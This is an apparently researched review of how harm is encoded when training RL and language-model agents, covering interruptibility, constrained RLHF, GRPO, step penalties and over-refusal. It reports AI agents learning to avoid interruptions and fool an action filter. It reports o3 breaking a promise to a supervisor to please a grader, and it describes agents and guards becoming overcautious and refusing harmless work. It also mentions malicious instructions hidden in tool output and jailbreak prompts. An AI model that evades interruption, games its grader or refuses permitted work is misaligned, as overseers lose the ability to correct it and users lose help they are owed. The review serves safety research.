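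*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) looks for learning rules that remove the incentive. It calls an agent *safely interruptible* if, in the long run, the agent learns to act as though nobody would interrupt it again. Its example is a warehouse robot that earns 1 point for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting one indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to switch the robot off and bring it in. If the robot learns from these rescues as part of its task, carrying boxes earns 0.5 on average, so it learns to stay indoors.

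Their first step is to change what a stop does. It no longer ends the episode, but temporarily replaces the agent's actions with others, such as standing still. What the agent learns then depends on how its update counts the future. After a step with reward r that leads to state s′, the estimated value of the action moves towards

- r + γ max Q(s′, a) in *Q-learning*, which uses the best action available in s′
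- r + γ Q(s′, a) in *Sarsa*, where a is the action actually carried out next
- r + γ Q(s′, a) in *Safe Sarsa*, where a is an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even if an interruption overrides it

Suppose the agent would choose the best action in s′, worth 10, but an interruption forces one worth 2. Ignoring discounting, Q-learning and Safe Sarsa value s′ at 10, while Sarsa values it at 2, so only Sarsa learns to avoid places where people interrupt it. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) prevents this avoidance in a Sarsa agent by giving it the missing 8 points as compensation.

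The proofs assume a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, and interruptions that leave the agent some chance to act, so that it keeps exploring. They also assume that an interruption works by overriding the agent's actions. In the gridworld with the freezing tile, the freeze is part of the environment, so even a Q-learning agent has an incentive to press the button.

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) show that whether an agent learns to ignore overrides depends on whether its learning update uses the action substituted by the override. Q-learning, which can learn about one policy while following another, ignores overrides, but so can a version of Sarsa, which learns only about the policy it follows. Methods that judge a policy only by its total reward, such as evolution strategies, give the agent an incentive to avoid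 situations where an override is likely and to choose actions that don't trigger one. Langlois and Everitt also mention an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to fool a learned action filter.

Leike and colleagues also classify policy-gradient methods as not safely interruptible, though a simple change sometimes fixes this. These methods include PPO and TRPO, which trained many of the agents in the experiments on penalties and limits. Like Safe Sarsa, truncation still counts the value of the future that the stop cut off.

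An agent that ignores interruptions when learning won't learn from the harm that prompted them, so the designer has to encode that harm separately, for instance as a penalty. Langlois and Everitt add that such an agent won't learn to avoid damaging its own motors, since that damage, like an interruption, changes which actions it carries out.

### Learning what the grader wants

In language-model training, an automatic grader often supplies the reward. A model may learn to do what the developer wants, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

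Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The documents described only what each party wanted, so the copies had no examples of model behavior to imitate. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

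The models came from different stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In 14 tests of coding style, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks, later versions also tended to follow the grader more over users or developers, though the strength of the trend varied. Results changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, which makes it less likely that later versions simply absorbed the documents better. Training a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to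 86 percentage points.

The study didn't compare ways of encoding harm, but it is relevant to any that affect a model's grade, such as a fixed penalty, a Lagrange multiplier or a zero for a failed attempt. These all teach the model what the grader penalizes. The later version of o3 was honest 91% of the time when it believed honesty would be rewarded, and a model could likewise avoid harm because it expected a reward. It would then have no reason to avoid harm when it believed that nobody was grading it or that the grader rewarded only results. A penalty that a program can check makes the grade more accurate, but it doesn't change whether the model is pursuing the grade.

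Højmark and colleagues warn that further training against bad behaviour may not fix this either, because it might only change the model's beliefs about where the grader penalises that behaviour. Low harm during graded training is weak evidence of how the model will act elsewhere, since a model that pursues high grades and one that shares the developer's aims would both avoid harm while being graded.

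## How is harm encoded when language-model agents are trained?

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. In reinforcement learning, each token is an action and the text so far is the state. When the model only answers questions, an episode is one complete answer, and the reward usually comes at the end. A language-model *agent* also uses tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a telephone. Its episode, often called a *rollout*, is a sequence of tool calls and their results, and any call can do harm.

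Sensors can detect a robot's collisions but not a harmful sentence, so a language-model agent's harm signal has to come from another source. This may be a model trained on human judgements, a general-purpose language model acting as a judge, or a program that checks each action against written rules. The designer also has to decide whether a penalty applies to the whole episode or only to the step that did the harm.

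A language model can always avoid harm by refusing requests, just as the delivery robot can by staying at the depot. Researchers call refusing harmless requests *over-refusal*. Researchers who measure only harm can't distinguish over-refusal from good judgement.

### Separate scores for help and harm

Ordinary training on human feedback uses one reward model for overall quality. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) replaced it with two models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, detailed instructions are the more helpful answer and a refusal is the safer one, so a single ranking forces the rater to trade one against the other. Crowdworkers instead marked each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, and then ranked answers to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed 69% of the time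 on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single ranking.

The reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings. The harm model learned from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, so it scores unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below. Dai and colleagues wanted a hard constraint that kept every answer's harm score at or below zero, but this is difficult to train. They instead limited the average harm score and enforced the limit with a Lagrange multiplier.

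Because scores can be negative, limiting the average score to zero doesn't ban all harm. For example, three harmless answers that score −1 each offset a harmful one that scores +3. Dai and colleagues therefore include a setting that moves the limit below zero.

"Safe RLHF" trained Alpaca-7B, an early chat model, in three rounds. The share of harmful answers on its test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human evaluators also found the final model more helpful, by a margin that corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons with the original. But every round added new human labels, and from the second round the researchers also added prompts that had provoked harmful answers, so not all of the improvement can be attributed to the Lagrange multiplier.

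In a better test of the encoding, Dai and colleagues replaced the multiplier with a fixed penalty and tried seven weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the objectives better but still did worse than the multiplier on both, as judged by GPT-4.

Later work kept the two scores and changed the constraint or the way of enforcing it. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that also take images and still alternates between updating the model and the multiplier. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several other successors. HC-RLHF requires the limit to hold with high confidence, RAD constrains the whole distribution of harm scores, and SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning.

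### A fixed penalty that starts at the limit

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, returned to a fixed weight. Their objective is to maximise

E[R] − w × max(0, E[C] − d)

Unlike an ordinary penalty, this one applies only to the amount by which average harm exceeds the limit d. With a limit of 0.1 bumps per trip and any weight above 20, the delivery robot's only optimal policy is to take the short route exactly half the time. No ordinary penalty weight can guarantee this result. The new penalty can because it depends on average harm over many trips, so no single trip has a fixed penalty.

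If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, a penalty weight of at least R_max/ε keeps the best policy's average harm at most ε above the limit. In practice, Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate weight by experiment. During training, the penalty applies at full strength when average harm is over the limit and is otherwise zero. Despite the word "certifiable", the guarantee covers only average harm, as did the guarantee it replaces.

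They also changed the harm model, training it only on safe and unsafe labels. They object to rankings because comparing two safe answers forces the model to give one of them a higher harm score. Five answers to a prompt produce ten comparisons but only five labels, so the comparisons can push a safe answer's score above zero. Dai and colleagues, however, had found that a safety classifier's signal reduced harm much less than their combined model did. The two teams used different labelled data, which may explain the disagreement.

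On 1,172 prompts, people judged the new model's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 677 cases and more harmful in 455. They judged it more helpful in 602 cases and less helpful in 503. The new model also gave safe answers to 106 of 120 *jailbreak* prompts, which disguise a harmful request, compared with 22 for Safe RLHF. But the harm model used to score the jailbreak answers had also been used to train the new model.

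These results don't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the harm model, and the harm model clearly mattered. Of 1,000 answers from Safe RLHF, the method's own harm model classified only 94 as safe, while human reviewers confirmed that at least 714 were safe.

### When training compares answers within a group

Many language models are now trained with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This removes the need for a separate value function, but it can cancel a Lagrange multiplier.

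Suppose two answers to a harmful request have harm probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, and each earns a reward of 1 − (1 + λ)p, where p is its harm probability and λ is the multiplier. With λ = 0, the rewards are 0.9 and 0.7. With λ = 4, they are 0.5 and −0.5. In both cases, subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1 and −1, so raising λ has no effect on learning.

When the score also contains other objectives, the multiplier still has some effect, but it is distorted. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that changing one multiplier also changes the relative weight of the reward and the other constraints. To correct this, they normalise each objective separately before applying the multipliers.

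In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) used this remedy on a small model that takes images and text. Han set a 10% limit on harmful answers to harmful requests and another 10% limit on refusals of harmless ones. A designer can thus limit over-caution directly instead of relying on the reward for helpfulness to prevent it.

The detector, a separate language model that estimated the probability that each answer was harmful or a refusal, caused a second problem. It put the refusal rate at 18% when the true rate was 2%. The true rate would have had to be negative to bring the measured rate down to 10%, so the multiplier for refusals kept rising. This pushed the model being trained to refuse less, which worked against the limit on harm. Han corrected the estimates with about 200 labelled answers per question, but kept the original scores in the basic reward because they distinguish more finely between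 similar answers.

The table gives results for 1,037 prompts designed to provoke harm and 100 harmless ones. The trained models are averages over three runs.

| Model | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.1% | 3% |
| Before training, with an instruction to decline harmful requests | 5.0% | 25% |
| GRPO without limits | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Limits, uncorrected detector | 7.6% | 2.7% |
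| Limits, corrected detector | 4.8% | 4.0% |

The row without limits already includes a penalty, because the reward for answering a harmful request was 1 minus the estimated harm. The corrected limits roughly halved the remaining harm. The instruction alone reduced harm almost as much, but made the model refuse a quarter of harmless requests. With standard normalisation and the corrected detector, the limits did not help, and harm was 10.2%.

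Han also compared a limit with fixed weights, using a different detector and one run per setting. With the limit, harm was 7.6%, and the multiplier peaked at 2 before settling at 1.42. A constant weight of 2 did about as well, at 8.1%, but a constant weight of 1.42, the multiplier's final value, left harm at 12.0%, almost the same as with no limit. However, the limit's benefit varied between runs, from 0.2 to 5.7 percentage points.

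### Penalties on single steps

These methods score an answer once, when it is complete. An agent that uses tools can reach a good outcome by unacceptable means. For example, it might settle a billing dispute by repeatedly phoning someone who has asked not to be called. A reward based only on the outcome does not penalize those calls, and it encourages them if they settle more disputes.

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) keeps the reward for the outcome and adds a penalty for each action that breaks a fixed rule, such as "read a file before changing it". A program checks every action, together with the situation just before it, against these rules. The penalty applies to the tokens of the offending action, so training makes that action less likely in that situation. The full method also gives credit for actions that meet a requirement, starts training with a few scripted examples of compliant behaviour,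 and phases out the extra signals once the agent complies. It normalises the step scores separately from the outcome reward.

Step penalties also address a weakness of GRPO. If all the attempts in a group fail, they have the same outcome score, so the agent learns nothing from them. A step penalty gives a failed attempt that ran a destructive command a lower score than the others, so the agent can learn to avoid the command before it has solved any task.

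Li and Shi tested this on TerminalBench, where an agent carries out tasks with real shell commands inside an isolated container. The violations were destructive commands, such as deleting a directory tree or dropping a database. The agent was Qwen3-4B, a small model, and they trained each version five times.

| | Outcome reward and step penalties | Outcome reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 9.7% | 12.2% |
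| Violations per episode | 0.66 | 3.71 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |

Violations fell almost sixfold with the penalty. Task success differed by less than the spread between runs, so Li and Shi treat it as equal. The penalised agent took about three times as many productive actions as the other agent, so the penalty did not make it passive. It committed one violation for every 20 productive actions, compared with nearly one per action for the other agent.

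The credits, rather than the penalties, may explain part of the rise in activity. In a similar test on software repair, Li and Shi acknowledge that the credits directly rewarded some of the actions they counted as productive. The model was also too weak to solve most of the TerminalBench tasks, so the result can't show whether a capable agent would keep its success rate. Simpler simulated tasks in system administration and customer service give some evidence that it would, since agents with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters solved most of them under the full method, broke almost no rules, and took about as many actions as before.

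In another test, Li and Shi replaced the rules with the model's own judgement of its actions. This self-critic caught every violation, and about 6% of its alarms were false. Agents averaged 0.94 violations per episode with the self-critic and 0.38 with the rules, and only those trained with the rules solved any tasks. Their reported success rate was 33%, with a standard deviation of 47 points over three runs. One complete success and two complete failures would give those figures, yet Li and Shi call the rules decisive in every run.

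### Judging the whole rollout

A judge that reads the entire rollout can also consider when harm occurred. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that encounters a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. One version refuses immediately, while another follows the instruction for several steps and then stops. Neither completes the malicious task, so a score based on the final result may be the same for both.

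One method has the agent write an explicit safety check before risky actions and gives it a refusal tool that ends the task. The agent produces four rollouts for each task. A language model compares every pair and picks the safer and more appropriate one, and each rollout's reward depends on how many comparisons it wins. Each comparison covers both safety and usefulness, so the method has no separate harm signal.

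To test the effect of the comparisons, Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B again with a judge that scored each rollout on its own. Without comparisons, the harm score on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks and harmless counterparts, rose from 0.09 to 0.14, and the agent's refusal rate on harmful tasks fell from 87% to 79%. The success rate of malicious instructions in the user's prompt rose from 42% to 51%.

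The judge can only compare behaviour that the agent produces. If all four rollouts follow the malicious instruction, the best is the one that stops earliest. A step penalty would lower the score of the harmful action in every rollout, but it requires a rule for detecting that action.

### Refusal and inaction

The agents in Li and Shi's main tests kept attempting their tasks because the outcome still earned a reward. In a theorem-proving test, Li and Shi removed that reward and penalised only invalid proof steps. Success fell to almost zero in all three runs, because agents could most reliably avoid invalid steps by not attempting a proof.

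Badly chosen rules had a similar effect in simulated airline customer service. When Li and Shi trained an agent with general rules such as "confirm before calling", it soon stopped making risky tool calls altogether, including those it needed to help the customer. With rules drawn from the airline's own policies, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, the agent didn't stop making these calls. It still did no better on average than an agent trained on the outcome alone, because the rules could establish which changes were allowed but not which one the customer wanted.

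From this, Li and Shi conclude that a rule should penalise a specific bad action and never the absence of progress, since an agent can avoid a penalty on unproductive steps by doing nothing. They also recommend pairing each penalty with credit for the acceptable alternative. An agent can earn that credit only if it tries the alternative, so they include scripted examples.

Training for safety does not always increase refusals. In Agarwal and colleagues' tests, the effect depended on the model's starting point:

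| Model | Harmless tasks refused, before and after | Harmful tasks refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% → 15% | 74% → 87% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 13% → 23% | 86% → 89% |
| Phi-4 | 43% → 19% | 94% → 88% |

Phi-4 had been overcautious, and training made it much more willing to do harmless tasks but somewhat less safe, with its harm score rising from 0.06 to 0.09. After training, Qwen3-4B-Thinking refused more harmless tasks and only slightly more harmful ones, but the success rate of malicious instructions in the user's prompt fell from 46% to 29%.

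Over-caution can also come from a separate guard. In *SafeMCP*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) did not train the agent itself but trained a guard model that sits between the agent and its tools. The guard predicts the result of each proposed tool call, blocks the call if the result would be unsafe, and removes tools that could cause harm at the next step.

The guard's reward has one part for classifying the next situation correctly and another for removing the right tools. The second part falls gradually as the guard keeps more of the dangerous tools or removes more of the harmless ones, and depends mainly on whichever error is worse. Wang and colleagues compared this with a binary version that gives credit only for a perfect selection. Under the binary rule, a guard that removes four of five dangerous tools scores the same as one that removes none.

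| Guard's training | Score on harmful requests | Score on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| Binary tool reward | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| Graded tool reward | 0.19 | 0.69 |

The scores come from AgentHarm and measure how much of each task the agent completed, so a low score is good on harmful requests and bad on harmless ones. Both rewards reduced harm equally, but the binary reward also made the agent less useful, which measuring harm alone would not have shown. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss of usefulness to the lack of credit for near misses, which pushed the guard towards removing too much.

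*AgentBoundary* (2026) reports task success, unsafe behaviour and over-refusal separately. It counts a forbidden action as unsafe even if the agent only proposes it. It doesn't count a failure through lack of skill as over-refusal unless the record shows that the agent misjudged the task as unsafe or forbidden.

### Early termination and observation

Researchers have rarely tested the other two encodings on language-model agents. The nearest equivalents to early termination let the agent decide when to stop. Agarwal and colleagues give it a refusal tool, and *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) adds a "quit" action that ends the task at once. Neither method ends a rollout in response to a rule the agent has already broken.

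Ending an episode when the agent causes harm might teach a weak agent very little, because an agent that rarely succeeds has little later reward to lose. Under GRPO, which compares the scores of attempts within a group, the rule can have no effect. If every attempt in a group would have failed anyway, ending one early still leaves all the outcome scores at zero.

False alarms would also add up over a long task. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) studies this problem for a system that stops agents likely to fail, to save computing time. A rollout has to pass every check to finish, so with ten independent checks, a 2% false-alarm rate per check would stop about 18% of the rollouts that would have succeeded. *ToolSafe* (2026) uses the history so far to assess each proposed tool call before it runs. Such a detector could supply the signal for termination, but its false alarms would add up too.

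*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) is the closest test of harm as an observation. It extends Sauté RL's harm budget to text, tracking how much of the budget remains as the model writes and using that number to guide the choice of text. Because the method doesn't train the model, it can't show what a model would learn from seeing its own record of violations.

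An explicit record might add less for a language-model agent than for a robot, because the agent's input often includes its earlier tool calls. It could still help, since Quint and colleagues' robots benefited from a summary of information their sensors already provided. But the record has to be accurate. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) argues that showing agents the state of their constraints is not enough if some tool calls go unlogged or one agent passes work to another under outdated limits. An agent with an incomplete record would overestimate its remaining harm budget.
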